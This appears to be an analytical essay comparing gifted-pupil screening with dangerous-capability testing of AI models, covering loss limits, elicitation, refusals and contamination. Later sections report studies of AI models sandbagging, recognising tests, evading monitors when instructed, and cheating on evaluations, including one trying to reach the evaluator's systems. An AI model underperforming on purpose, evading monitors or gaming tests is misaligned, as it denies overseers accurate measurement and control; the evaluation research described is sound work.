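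*OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a plan in which developers would agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and promise not to cross them until they understand and can monitor their models better. Pachocki, the chief scientist, did not say where the first limit should be. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, then called for limits too.

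OpenAI also reported a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and below 0.8 for its latest models. Across that range, lower loss has gone with greater ability. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that loss has held up well as a measure of progress while many benchmarks became obsolete.

Within a narrower range the relationship breaks down. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, answered Pachocki on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the data but objected that loss takes no account of reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which a model learns to solve problems and write code. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives the figures Kaplan used, with ability measured on Anthropic's internal version of Epoch's index:

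| OpenAI model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

Three models with almost the same loss have scores that differ by 22 points, and the model with the lowest loss scores below two of the others. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

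This is a serious problem for a limit on loss, which matters most for models close to it. A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let the more capable o3 through. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to set a lower bound on a model's ability but no upper bound. A developer could reasonably treat a very low loss as a warning, but should not treat a higher one as reassurance.

Kaplan also objects that developers could change their training to make the loss look worse without making the model less able, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026). Kaplan's other objection is that a cap on the first stage of training would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that depart from human intentions. Anthropic competes with OpenAI, but the figures in the table support the main objection regardless of Anthropic's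 motives. Applying one limit to every company would also require a common text for measuring loss, since each company now uses its own data and units.

Kaplan would keep loss as one measure, alongside a score for the finished model's overall ability, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. As with the spatial tests, a different measure may separate the strongest when one no longer does.

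METR's analysis raises the separate problem of timing. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's results on a fixed sample of its own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. A developer with a loss of 0.90 would take about four and a half years to reach a limit of 0.80 at the earlier rate, but less than eight months at the later one.

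Whether the faster rate will last is uncertain. On the forum LessWrong, gw (*gw's Shortform*, 2026) argued that OpenAI had failed to scale up the first stage of training for two years and then applied two years of research at once. If so, part of the drop came from catching up, and extending the steeper line would exaggerate future progress.

Broader measures of capability did not show the same break in trend. On 5 December, METR researchers proposed the hypothesis that models differ in how well they use additional output, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). If it is right, two models that predict text equally well could still differ in how much they gain from working longer on a problem, and a limit based on loss would not distinguish between them.

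## What is lost when a cheap screen decides who gets the full test

A weak correlation between a cheap screen and a better test does the most damage when the screen decides who takes the test. In many American schools, for example, a teacher nominates the pupils who seem gifted, and only those pupils take the test that decides who gets a place.

If a teacher nominates a child who is diligent but not exceptional, the child will probably score below the cutoff, which corrects the mistake and wastes only one test. But if the teacher overlooks a brilliant child, that child never takes the test, so even a more accurate test would not correct the mistake.

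### How many children a nomination stage misses

McBee, Peters and Miller, who calculated the sensitivity of a single test, also modelled what happens when nomination comes first. Each child in their model has four scores: a true and an observed score on the nomination, and a true and an observed score on the test. Even an informal nomination counts as a score, because they assume that a teacher mentally ranks the class and names everyone above a certain level. The four scores are jointly normal, meaning that each follows a bell curve and any two are related along a straight line. Then

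sensitivity = P(N > ν and X > τ, given T > τ),

where N is the observed nomination score and ν its cutoff, X and T are the observed and true test scores, and τ is the 90th percentile. Without a nomination stage, the condition N > ν disappears. An extra condition can only make the probability smaller, so no screen, however good, can raise sensitivity.

With a test reliability of 0.95, the model gives these results for 1,000 pupils, 100 of whom are truly above the threshold:

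| Correlation of screen with test | Screening cutoff | Children tested | Sensitivity | Gifted children found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no screen | none | 1,000 | 0.843 | 84 | 16 |
| 0.70 | 55th percentile | 450 | 0.795 | 80 | 13 |
| 0.70 | 90th percentile | 100 | 0.428 | 43 | 4 |
| 0.48 | 50th percentile | 500 | 0.709 | 71 | 12 |
| 0.48 | 90th percentile | 100 | 0.280 | 28 | 3 |

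The correlation of 0.48 is a published figure for a commercial teacher rating scale and the Cognitive Abilities Test, a group test used in many schools. McBee, Peters and Miller think 0.70 is about the highest correlation a nomination can be expected to reach.

In the last row, the school misses 72 of its 100 gifted children. The test alone would have missed 16, and the other 56 would have passed if allowed to sit it. The programme also has only 31 children instead of 100, a drop that random error in a test can't cause.

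A teacher who is asked to name the gifted children will naturally set a high bar. But then a child has to be in the top tenth twice, on two measures that agree only moderately. The weaker the agreement, the lower the screening cutoff has to be. The next table shows the highest cutoff that costs the school no more than a tenth of its sensitivity:

| Correlation of screen with test | Highest screening cutoff | Share of pupils who still need the test |
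|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 25th percentile | 75% |
| 0.50 | 42nd percentile | 58% |
| 0.70 | 63rd percentile | 37% |
| 0.90 | 85th percentile | 15% |

Teachers should nominate nearly every pupil they consider above average, even when the nomination process is good. If the process is poor, the school has to test most of its pupils anyway, so nomination saves little.

Screening can still be worth it. Testing all 1,000 pupils takes about 12 tests for each gifted child found, while screening with a correlation of 0.70 and a cutoff at the 55th percentile takes fewer than 6. The 550 tests saved would have found only about five more gifted children, at roughly 115 tests each, and a school might reasonably prefer to spend that money on teaching. But the number of tests per child found is a poor guide by itself, because it keeps falling as the screen gets stricter. The strictest screen in the first table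 needs fewer than four tests per child found but misses almost three-quarters of the gifted children.

Data from real classrooms are close to these calculations. According to *Improving Identification Practices in Gifted Education*, a summary from the American research centre NCRGE, fewer than a third of the pupils in the top 10% on an ability test are also in the top 10% on teacher ratings. Almost 30% of the pupils in the test's top 10% are outside the top 30% on teacher ratings, and in some datasets almost half are. A correlation of 0.48 between the test and the ratings would give 31% and 36% for these two figures.

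One problem is that teachers use the rating scales differently. NCRGE attributes 10% to 25% of the variation in ratings to which teacher filled in the form. At 25%, a child whom an average teacher would place at the 90th percentile could easily come out at the 78th with a stricter teacher.

### A Florida district tests everyone

Card and Giuliano (2016), in *Universal screening increases the representation of low-income and minority students*, studied a large Florida district that changed how it selected pupils for IQ testing but kept the same IQ thresholds for gifted status. State law set the threshold at 130, or 116 for pupils who qualified for subsidised school lunches or were still learning English. Until 2005, pupils took the IQ test mainly because a parent or teacher had referred them. That spring, the district began giving every second-grader a classroom test of nonverbal reasoning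 that took less than an hour. Pupils who scored at least 130, or 115 if they were in either of the groups with the lower IQ threshold, qualified for referral to a psychologist for the full IQ test.

The two economists compared almost 40,000 third-graders from the two years before the change with about 38,000 from the two years after. The share identified as gifted rose from 3.3% to 5.5%. Among disadvantaged pupils it rose from 1.4% to 4.3%, and after an adjustment for existing trends, their odds of being identified rose by 174%. The odds rose by 118% for Hispanic pupils and 74% for Black pupils, while the 12% rise for White pupils was too small to distinguish from chance.

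There is good evidence that the screening, rather than some other change in those years, raised the gifted share. In matched schools elsewhere in Florida, the share barely moved, from 3.5% to 3.7%. The district cut its funding for IQ testing in 2007 and suspended the screening in 2010, and by 2011 its gifted share had returned to its original level.

A fifth of the newly identified disadvantaged pupils had IQs of 130 or more, far above the 116 they needed. On average, the newly identified group had about the same IQ as the disadvantaged pupils whom parents and teachers would have referred anyway, but scored lower on the state's reading and mathematics tests. Parents and teachers had apparently been choosing pupils who did well in their schoolwork. TEMPO's *Universal Screening for Gifted Education* reports that pupils found through universal screening made academic gains similar to those of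 pupils found by referral.

The district still had a first stage, since the classroom test was itself a cheap screen. But parents and teachers could still refer children who did badly on it, so a child now had two ways to reach the psychologist instead of one. For pupils who weren't disadvantaged, the screening cutoff was as high as the IQ threshold, which is too strict by the logic of the tables above, so the district probably still missed some children.

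Some pupils may also have been lost after the IQ test. After the reform, 7.1% of pupils had a recorded IQ above their threshold, but only 5.5% had gifted status. The final decision also depended on the views of parents and teachers and a checklist of gifted behaviour, which could explain part of the gap.

Card and Giuliano acknowledge that evidence from one district is limited. Their district started with an unusually low gifted rate and had a lower IQ threshold for disadvantaged pupils, and both may have made the reform more effective there than it would be elsewhere.

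### What a better screen leaves unchanged

A fairer first stage finds children who already meet the standard, but it doesn't help those who might have met it after better teaching. In *The (Conference) Room Where it Happens*, Dixson, Peters and colleagues (2025) studied another large district. After accounting for ability, achievement and teacher ratings, they found that Black, Hispanic and low-income pupils were 1.3 to 5.4 times as likely as Asian American or higher-income pupils to be identified as gifted. These pupils were still underrepresented, because fewer of them had high scores.

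This is compatible with the Florida result. In Florida, children who could reach the required IQ were not being tested, and a new screen could fix that. Where the scores themselves differ, Dixson and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to unequal opportunities to learn before testing, which no screen can fix.

Changing how a district combines its measures doesn't close the gap either. *The Limits of Multiple Measures to Increase Equity in Gifted Programs* (Long, Peters and colleagues, 2024) used data from seven districts that had an ability test, achievement tests and teacher ratings for every pupil in one grade. It compared 64 hypothetical systems, using 16 ways of combining the results, each with two cutoffs and two sets of norms. None produced proportional representation. The full article, *How you identify determines who you identify* (2026), adds that systems that selected similar groups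 on average often picked markedly different children.

### "And", "or" and "mean"

A school that uses several measures has to decide how to combine them. *Combining Scores in Multiple-Criteria Assessment Systems* (McBee, Peters and Waterman, 2014) compares three rules. Under an "and" rule, a child must reach the cutoff on every measure; under an "or" rule, on at least one; and under a "mean" rule, on the average of them all. Lee (2021), a dissertation on gifted identification, reports that the "and" rule identifies the fewest children and the "or" rule the most.

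Suppose a school gives 1,000 pupils two equivalent tests, each with a reliability of 0.80, and wants the 100 with the highest true scores. It sets the cutoff at the 90th percentile of a single test. The usual bell-curve model gives:

| Rule | Flagged | Gifted children found | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One test only | 100 | 68 | 32 | 32 |
| "And" | 56 | 50 | 50 | 6 |
| "Mean" | 88 | 71 | 29 | 17 |
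| "Or" | 144 | 86 | 14 | 58 |

Under the "and" rule, a gifted child who has bad luck on either test can be kept out. The "or" rule can let in children who aren't gifted, since good luck on one test is enough. Averaging the scores partly cancels their errors, so it produces fewer misses and fewer false alarms than a single test.

Much of the difference comes from how many children each rule flags. If the school adjusts the cutoffs so that every rule flags 100 children, the three rules each find between 73 and 76 of the gifted ones. Lee describes a similar result from a 2018 study by Joni Lakin, in which "or" and "mean" rules admitted more pupils from underrepresented groups, but all three rules gave similar diversity for a programme of fixed size.

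The choice of rule matters more when the tests measure different things. If two abilities were unrelated, only one child in a hundred would be in the top tenth on both, and an "and" rule would exclude nearly every child who was brilliant at one of them. *A Simple Procedure for Combining Ability Test Scores* (Lohman and Renzulli, 2007) therefore recommends averaging scores within a subject area and using an "or" rule between areas. A school combines a child's verbal reasoning score with the reading score, combines the quantitative and nonverbal reasoning scores with the mathematics score, and uses whichever total is higher.

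Few children do well on two tests at once, so the points system ranks a child at the 94th percentile on both verbal reasoning and reading at about the 96th overall. Teacher ratings count separately. A good rating can get a child with somewhat lower scores into an enrichment programme, and most schools would still admit a child with top scores and a poor rating. But a child between the 80th and 95th percentiles loses a place in that programme if the rating is poor.

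Nomination followed by a test is also an "and" rule, since a student must pass both steps and the school can stop after the first failure. Florida's reform added an "or" before the test, so that students could reach it without being nominated.

### When automated tests decide whether people test an AI model

AI developers have good reasons to screen. A computer can run thousands of test questions overnight, while a trial of how much a model helps novices may need more than 800 people. Few experts can judge whether a model's advice on pathogens would work, and testing every minor version would leave them less time for the one that needed full testing.

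Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a low score on the automated evaluations can end the testing, although the Safety Advisory Group can still order a "deep dive". The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, works similarly during a model's development. Signatories run lighter tests at set points and extend the assessment if the results warrant it. But they must carry out a full assessment before the model goes on the market, whatever the lighter tests found. This design is safer because the lighter tests affect only the timing of the full assessment.

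How much a screen misses depends on how well the automated score predicts the result of the full test, and there are too few human trials to estimate that. If the correlation among leading models were around 0.40, a school with an equally predictive screen would have to test about two-thirds of its pupils to keep nine-tenths of its sensitivity. That figure doesn't carry over to a developer, who has no population of models to take percentiles from. But a weakly predictive screen still misses more cases when its cutoff is high, which is a reason to set the automated cutoff well below the level of real concern.

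Automated tests have an advantage over a teacher's impression because a developer can choose tasks that anyone with the dangerous ability would find easy. A model that can't solve beginners' hacking exercises is very unlikely to break into a well-defended network, so failing them is strong evidence that it lacks that ability, even if passing them means little. Such a screen would miss almost no model with the ability, provided that failures reflect what the model can do and not a bad prompt or a missing tool. But it stops saving money once every new model passes, and leading models in 2026 pass many easy tests.

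### Triggers based on computing power or time

Some rules for when to run the full tests don't depend on the model's performance. In 2024 Google DeepMind aimed to run its dangerous-capability tests after every sixfold increase in effective compute, a measure that counts better algorithms as extra computing power, and after every three months of fine-tuning. Anthropic's policy of the same year called for a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of accumulated improvements. Both companies have since rewritten their policies. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk, and its developer must then evaluate it.

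The computing power used to train a model is a crude predictor of its ability, but it is known early and bad prompting can't lower it. Better methods let later models do the same things with less computing, so a fixed threshold misses more models over time. The AI Act partly covers this with an "or" rule, under which the European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, for example after a warning from its scientific panel.

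Testing at fixed intervals weakens in a different way, because models improve more between tests when progress is faster. If the length of task that leading models can finish doubles every 12 months, it rises by about 40% between two tests six months apart. At the recent rate of one doubling every 3.6 months, it roughly triples. To keep the protection it had at the slower rate, a developer has to test more than three times as often.

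OpenAI's framework applies to any new deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold, rather than using either kind of trigger. It counts every frontier model the company plans to release as such a deployment, which amounts to universal screening for those models. For smaller updates, someone at the company still has to notice that a model may have improved enough to need testing, much as a teacher has to notice a child before nominating them.

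### Requiring a model to pass several tests

In late 2025, OpenAI's safety reports on its coding models treated strong results on all three of its main cybersecurity tests as necessary, though not sufficient, for a High rating. This is an "and" rule. Suppose that a model truly above the threshold has an 80% chance of reaching the cutoff on each of three tests, that a model safely below it has a 10% chance, and that the errors are independent:

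| Rule for flagging | Chance of flagging the dangerous model | Chance of flagging the harmless one |
|---|---|---|
| Passes all three tests | 51% | 0.1% |
| Passes at least two | 90% | 3% |
| Passes at least one | 99% | 27% |

Requiring high scores on all three tests misses the dangerous model almost half the time. Requiring two of the three misses it much less often and adds few false alarms. Georgia's schools use a similar rule, requiring high scores in three of four categories. In practice the errors won't be independent. If the same poor setup holds a model back on every test, all three rules will miss it.

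An "and" rule makes more sense for a threshold defined by what a model can do alone than for one defined by how much it helps people. An attack may need several skills, and a model that can find a flaw in a program but can't exploit it couldn't carry out such an attack by itself. But a competent hacker could supply the missing step, so a model that passed only one test might be all that hacker needed.

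If the only question is whether to do more testing, the "or" rule has a strong claim, because a false alarm then costs one more round of tests. Skipping a full test makes sense only when

cost of the full test > P × (expected harm from a miss),

where P is the chance that the model is dangerous and the full test would have caught it. Suppose a trial costs $1 million, and a missed capability has a one-in-a-hundred chance of leading to $100 billion of damage. The expected harm from a miss is then $1 billion, and the developer should skip the trial only if P is below one in a thousand. These figures are invented, and they leave out delay and the shortage of experts, both of which favour screening. Even if those raised the true cost of the trial tenfold, an automated score would still have to bring P below 1% to justify stopping there.

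## When test conditions push a score below or above real ability

A model can fail a test because it lacks the ability or because the test didn't bring the ability out. More tests don't help tell these causes apart if they all have the same fault, such as a missing tool.

Since Lee Cronbach's work in the mid-twentieth century, psychologists have distinguished maximum performance (what someone can do when trying hard) from typical performance (what they usually do). Ability tests are meant to measure maximum performance, while school grades are closer to typical performance. Dangerous-capability evaluations are also meant to measure the maximum, because an attacker can keep adjusting prompts and tools until the model performs as well as it can.

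### Why repetition doesn't remove a shortfall

A test measures a child's maximum only if the child understands the instructions, can read the questions and tries. Let T be the child's true score when all of that holds, and let D be the points lost at every sitting when it doesn't:

X = T − D + E, with D ≥ 0.

Unlike the random error E, D does not average out over many sittings, so it is a bias.

Suppose a school's cutoff is an IQ score of 130 and a child's T is 135. On a test with a reliability of 0.90, the child passes 85% of the time under good conditions. If poor conditions lower the score by 10 points, the chance of passing falls to 15%. Averaging nine sittings under those poor conditions cuts the random error to a third of its size but doesn't restore the lost points, so the chance of passing drops below 0.1% and the school almost certainly rejects a child who qualifies.

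### Children who score below their ability

Florida's universal screening identified disadvantaged children who, on average, scored lower on school tests than referred children of similar IQ. A school that judged ability by those test scores would have thought them less able.

But regression to the mean can produce a gap between IQ and achievement even when nothing is holding a child back. If IQ and reading scores correlate at 0.70 and use the same scale, children with an IQ of 140 will average 128 in reading, and about 5% of them will score below 110.

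A disability can hide a child's ability. A child with dyslexia, for example, may fail a written mathematics problem because they struggle to read it. Schools usually respond by changing the test conditions, such as by allowing extra time. *Test Accommodations for Students With Disabilities* (Sireci, Scarpati and Li, 2005) reviewed experiments on such changes and found that extra time raised scores for students with and without disabilities, though generally more for those with disabilities. So a higher score with extra time doesn't prove that a disability was hiding a child's ability, because the time limit may have lowered everyone's scores.

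Children who are still learning the language of the test lose points on verbal items, so many districts use nonverbal tests of shapes and patterns. Lohman, Korb and Lakin (2008), in *Identifying Academically Gifted English-Language Learners Using Nonverbal Tests*, gave three such tests to about 1,200 elementary pupils, and the English learners scored lower than the others on all three. Removing the words may not have removed all of the language disadvantage, or the two groups may have had different opportunities to learn. Florida lowers its IQ threshold for English learners by 14 points, which is a less precise remedy because a child who loses 3 points to the language barrier gets the same allowance as one who loses 14.

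### Practice and coaching

Practice, by contrast, raises scores. *Retesting in Selection Settings* (Hausknecht et al., 2007) combined 50 studies of people who took cognitive ability tests more than once. The average gain was 0.26 SDs, or about 4 IQ points, and it was larger for people who also had coaching or who took the identical test again. Most of this research was not about gifted programmes, so the figure is only a rough guide to how much a coached five-year-old gains.

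Four points make a large difference near a high cutoff. On a bell curve, 2.3% of children score above 130, but 4.1% would if they all gained 4 points. If half the applicants gain 4 points from practice, they will take about 64% of the places at a cutoff of 130 and about 70% at 145. Families who can pay for coaching therefore have the greatest advantage in the most selective programmes.

A little practice makes a score more accurate. A child who has never seen an answer sheet may lose points through confusion, which one practice session can prevent. But after fifty sessions on the same kinds of puzzle, the child may be applying a memorised method, and the score no longer measures how well the child reasons about something new. A school can reduce both problems by giving every child the same short practice test and then using unfamiliar questions in the real one.

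### How much elicitation adds

An AI system depends on its testers for good conditions. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists what testers can do. They can write prompts that break a task into steps, provide tools such as a command line or internet access, and generate several answers and pick the best. They can also run the model inside agent software that guides it through rounds of work and correction, or have several copies criticise one another's answers. AISI cites research that found gains comparable to training with 5 to 20 times as much computing power. Testers with enough access can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on similar tasks.

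Some measured gains are very large:

| What changed | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Hacking exercises, small open model | 2.0% solved | 7.7% solved |
| Different testers and setup | AI research tasks, Claude 3.6 Sonnet | score of 0.21 | score of 0.51 |
| Other researchers redid the test | One set of Meta's hacking tests | 5% | 100% |
| Token limit raised from 2.5 to 50 million | Hacking tasks, leading models in 2026 | 80% time horizon of 2 hours | 14 hours |

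The first result comes from *Cyber-Zero* (2025). The next two come from Zach Stein-Perlman's *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims*, which argues that developers often test their models with poor tools and setups. In Anthropic's tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored only 0.03 higher than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, but METR had measured the older model 0.30 higher than Anthropic did. Anthropic notes that its scores and METR's aren't directly comparable, but it is hard to judge either model when the difference between setups is ten times the difference between models. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites a similar 2024 finding by METR that elicitation mattered much more than the model version on some agent tasks.

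The last row is from AISI's *More compute, more capability* (July 2026). Tokens are the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and testers cap them to control costs. A cap cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI found that an agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's. No model completed a simulated network attack that would take an expert about 20 hours until it had at least 30 million tokens.

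A fixed token cap also understates progress, because newer models make better use of a large token budget. For models released in the past year, the growth trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. Cost is a weak reason to set a low cap on a single run. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that runs capped at 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average, and that about 8% of the tasks were solved only after the cap rose from 10 to 50 million. However, a full evaluation needs many tasks and repeated runs, so the total cost can still be high.

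Bigger computing budgets don't always raise scores. On a test of health advice, every model's score levelled off within its usual budget. AISI thinks extra computing helps most where an agent can check its own work, for instance by running a program or trying an attack. Hacking is one such area, so tests with small budgets are especially likely to underestimate ability there.

Safeguards can also push a score below real ability. When outsiders tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, some of their prompts never reached it. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered flagged prompts in Anthropic's own apps, while testers who used the programming interface got a refusal. A tester who didn't search the logs could have credited Fable 5 with another model's answers. AISI avoids this by testing with developers' filters switched off. It also turns internet access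 on, since a capable attacker would have it.

Testers who can't prevent refusals can at least calculate a range. If a model gets 60 of 100 questions right and refuses 20, its score is 60% if refusals count as failures and 80% if they count as successes. The upper figure is safer for ruling out a danger, but using it can make comparisons between models misleading. *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a commentary on OpenAI's latest system card, suggests that the few large jumps in the model's biology scores probably came from the adjustment for refusals.

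### When elicitation sets an upper limit

Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* examines when a developer who has tried hard to get the best out of a model can conclude that nobody else will get more. For misuse by people, the developer's testers must be at least as capable as the attackers they stand in for. In the notation above, the testers' D must be no larger than any later user's. Redwood Research gives the example of 100 full-time contractors, who are probably a match for lone terrorists but not for the whole open-source community.

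At least one developer accepts this in principle. Its policy, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), ties elicitation effort to the resources of the attackers the developer is worried about. The review rates this approach fairly highly but calls for the developer to state what resources it assumes those attackers have. Without that information, an outsider can't tell whether the testers did enough.

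Such a limit can easily be wrong. Meta concluded from its hacking tests that its model lacked dangerous abilities, but after the model's release, other researchers raised the score on one set of those tests from 5% to 100%. Stein-Perlman adds that the model still wasn't dangerous, but Meta's tests hadn't shown that.

AISI's figures suggest how fast a limit can go out of date. Raising the token budget 20-fold lengthened the horizon sevenfold, or about 1.6 times for each doubling. If that rate held at larger budgets, an attacker with ten times the testers' budget would reach a horizon about 4.5 times as long. Nobody has shown that it does, but more people will be able to afford larger budgets as prices fall.

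Redwood Research proposes repeating the evaluation as methods improve. This can work while the model stays on the developer's servers, because the developer can add safeguards or withdraw the model. Once the developer releases the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), it can do neither, and anyone with the skill can fine-tune the model. In October 2026 AISI reported that removing dangerous material from the training data of open protein models worked, but that the protection might not survive later fine-tuning.

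Fine-tuning can teach a model a new ability as well as reveal one it already had. A psychologist would care which of these happened, but a developer has less reason to if an attacker could afford the same training.

The argument for an upper limit is sound, but only for particular attackers and for a limited time. A developer that has tested a closed model with strong tools, fine-tuning and large budgets can defend a temporary limit with a safety margin. To defend a limit for an open model, the developer would have to predict what everyone else will discover.

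### Models that underperform on purpose

People sometimes fail tests deliberately, for example to support an injury claim. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) describes how clinicians catch some of them with multiple-choice questions. Someone who doesn't know the answers will score about as well as a guesser, so a much lower score means the person knows the answers and is avoiding them. On 100 questions with four options each, a guesser averages 25 right and gets 16 or fewer only about 2% of the time.

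The method did not carry over to small language models. When researchers told them to underperform, the models favoured certain answer positions instead of avoiding the right answers. The check would also miss a model that could score 80% but scores 50%, because 50% is still far above chance.

AI researchers call deliberate underperformance sandbagging. To study it, they build models with a known ability that ordinary tests miss, then check which methods recover it. In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter and colleagues (2025) found that better prompts recovered hidden ability on multiple-choice questions, but steering, which adjusts a model's internal activity directly, did not. On a programming task, only fine-tuning worked for the most resistant models. Combining methods helped, and the study recommends fine-tuning whenever testers have the access it requires.

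Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, made the problem harder by adding honest models that behaved oddly. One team prepared five models, and a second team had 160 working hours to identify the underperforming ones. The second team classified only one of the five correctly, flagging all three honest models and missing a sandbagging one. With 80 more hours and permission to train the models, it classified two correctly.

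Removing the shortfall was much easier than detecting it. Training on a single correct demonstration of the test task restored the full performance of every sandbagging model. It also raised the scores of some honest models, much as extra time helps students without disabilities, so a higher score didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. A developer who only wants to measure a model's ability can use the score after training without determining why the earlier score was lower. But Taylor and colleagues warn that a model that had developed its own reasons to underperform might be harder to restore than models trained to do so for an experiment.

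To hold back only in tests, a model has to recognise them. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, asked 12 models to judge whether transcripts came from tests or from real use. Given one of each, the models ranked the test as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Among each company's models, the newest did best.

Models also mention tests without being asked. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes results from Apollo Research, an outside evaluator. Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 41.1% of samples at a high effort setting and 50.6% at the maximum, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the high setting. When instructed to underperform, Astra could do so without the monitors detecting it.

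None of this shows that released models are hiding dangerous abilities of their own accord. Apollo was testing for deception and sabotage rather than skill, and Astra evaded the monitors because testers told it to. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 recognised tests more often than earlier models, with only modest effects on its behaviour so far. Poor tools and small budgets are better-documented causes of low scores. Still, models have the skills they would need to underperform deliberately, and those skills are growing. Testers can no longer rely on a model's written reasoning to reveal deliberate underperformance.

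### Scores that are too high

Points that don't come from the ability the test is meant to measure need a term of their own. Call it G:

X = T − D + G + E, with G ≥ 0.

Like D, it survives averaging. The two can cancel out, but only by luck.

One source of G is test items in the training data. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which adding six tests to a model's training material raised its average score on them from 42.5% to 53.3%. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports a more extreme case in a released model, Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base. After answering a question, the model went on to produce other questions from the same test, with answers. It reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a set of programming exercises, this way. When the researchers gave no credit for leaked items, its average over 20 tests fell from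 85.2% to 68.6%, and it dropped from first to last of four models.

That correction probably goes too far. It cut the model's HumanEval score from 100% to 3.7%, although the model might have solved many of those exercises without having seen them. Changing the tasks is a fairer check. The same researchers tested Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro on versions of 89 programming tasks with altered requirements or starting code, and its score fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. Some of the drop could be because the altered tasks were harder.

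Leaked problems seem to inflate scores most on difficult tasks. When *BenchChecker* (2026) removed leaked problems from SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, the success rates of the ten best entries fell by more than a fifth on bugs that take a person one to four hours, but by less than a tenth on quicker ones. Hard problems are the ones that should identify extreme ability. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) adds that leaked problems are worse at separating strong systems from weak ones.

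An agent can also find the answers during the test. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) notes that web searches can inflate scores even on tests that were clean when they were written. So internet access, which AISI allows to reduce D, can increase G. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) says that all four agent tests used on the Laguna coding models could be exploited, through web searches or solutions left in the files, and that the developer removed the leaked files before running the tests.

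Cheating of this sort has made at least one important measurement unreliable. In June 2026 METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which exploited faults in the tests more often than any public model METR had run with the same agent software. In one task it extracted hidden code that described the expected answer. The model's 50% time horizon was 11.3 hours if attempts that involved cheating counted as failures and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. Leaving those attempts out gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR didn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

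METR's standard method counts cheating as failure, which may understate ability because a model that took a shortcut might also have been able to solve the task honestly. The shortcut can also be evidence of a different skill. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes a hacking task that was impossible because of a configuration error. The model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own systems. It deserved no credit for the task, but someone worried about hacking would want to know about the attempt.

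Every model AISI checked tried to cheat, at rates from 7.8% of 475 runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4 (The Decoder, *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*). Asking the models afterwards whether they had cheated was unreliable, so AISI's staff read the transcripts before publishing any score.

A single test can contain large errors in both directions. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites two audits connected with SWE-bench. In one, 32.67% of successful fixes involved solutions already in the problem's description or comments. In the other, OpenAI examined 138 failures by its o3 model and blamed 59.4% on faulty tests. The audits covered different samples, but suppose both rates applied to a model that scored 70%. Removing the doubtful successes would lower its score to 47%, while counting the doubtful failures as successes would instead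 raise it to 88%.

A score can also be accurate for the test and still exaggerate what a model would do elsewhere. Test tasks usually have clear instructions and a definite end, and a simulated network may have nobody watching for intruders. In the rough comparison of METR's trend with jobs inside Google and OpenAI, horizons were 33 to 41 times shorter for the jobs, which suggests that the gap between test and workplace performance can be larger than any of the scoring errors.

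### When each error is larger

Scores are most likely to be too low when the tasks are private, new and long, the token budget is small, and staff check every success. AISI's hacking tests met these conditions under their old token limit. The leading models' time horizon grew sevenfold with a larger budget. Cheating, which would raise scores, was detected in fewer than one run in seven, and manual review removes the successes it produces.

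Scores are most likely to be too high on old public tests that a program scores and nobody reviews. Scores on short knowledge questions are also likely to be too high, because a leaked answer raises them a lot while a larger budget adds little. Clean tasks make scores too high as predictors of real-world harm, even if nobody has leaked or exploited anything.

Both errors get worse over time. As a public test's items spread through training data, new models' scores on it rise for reasons unrelated to ability. A low score on a private test becomes less reassuring as tools improve and computing gets cheaper.

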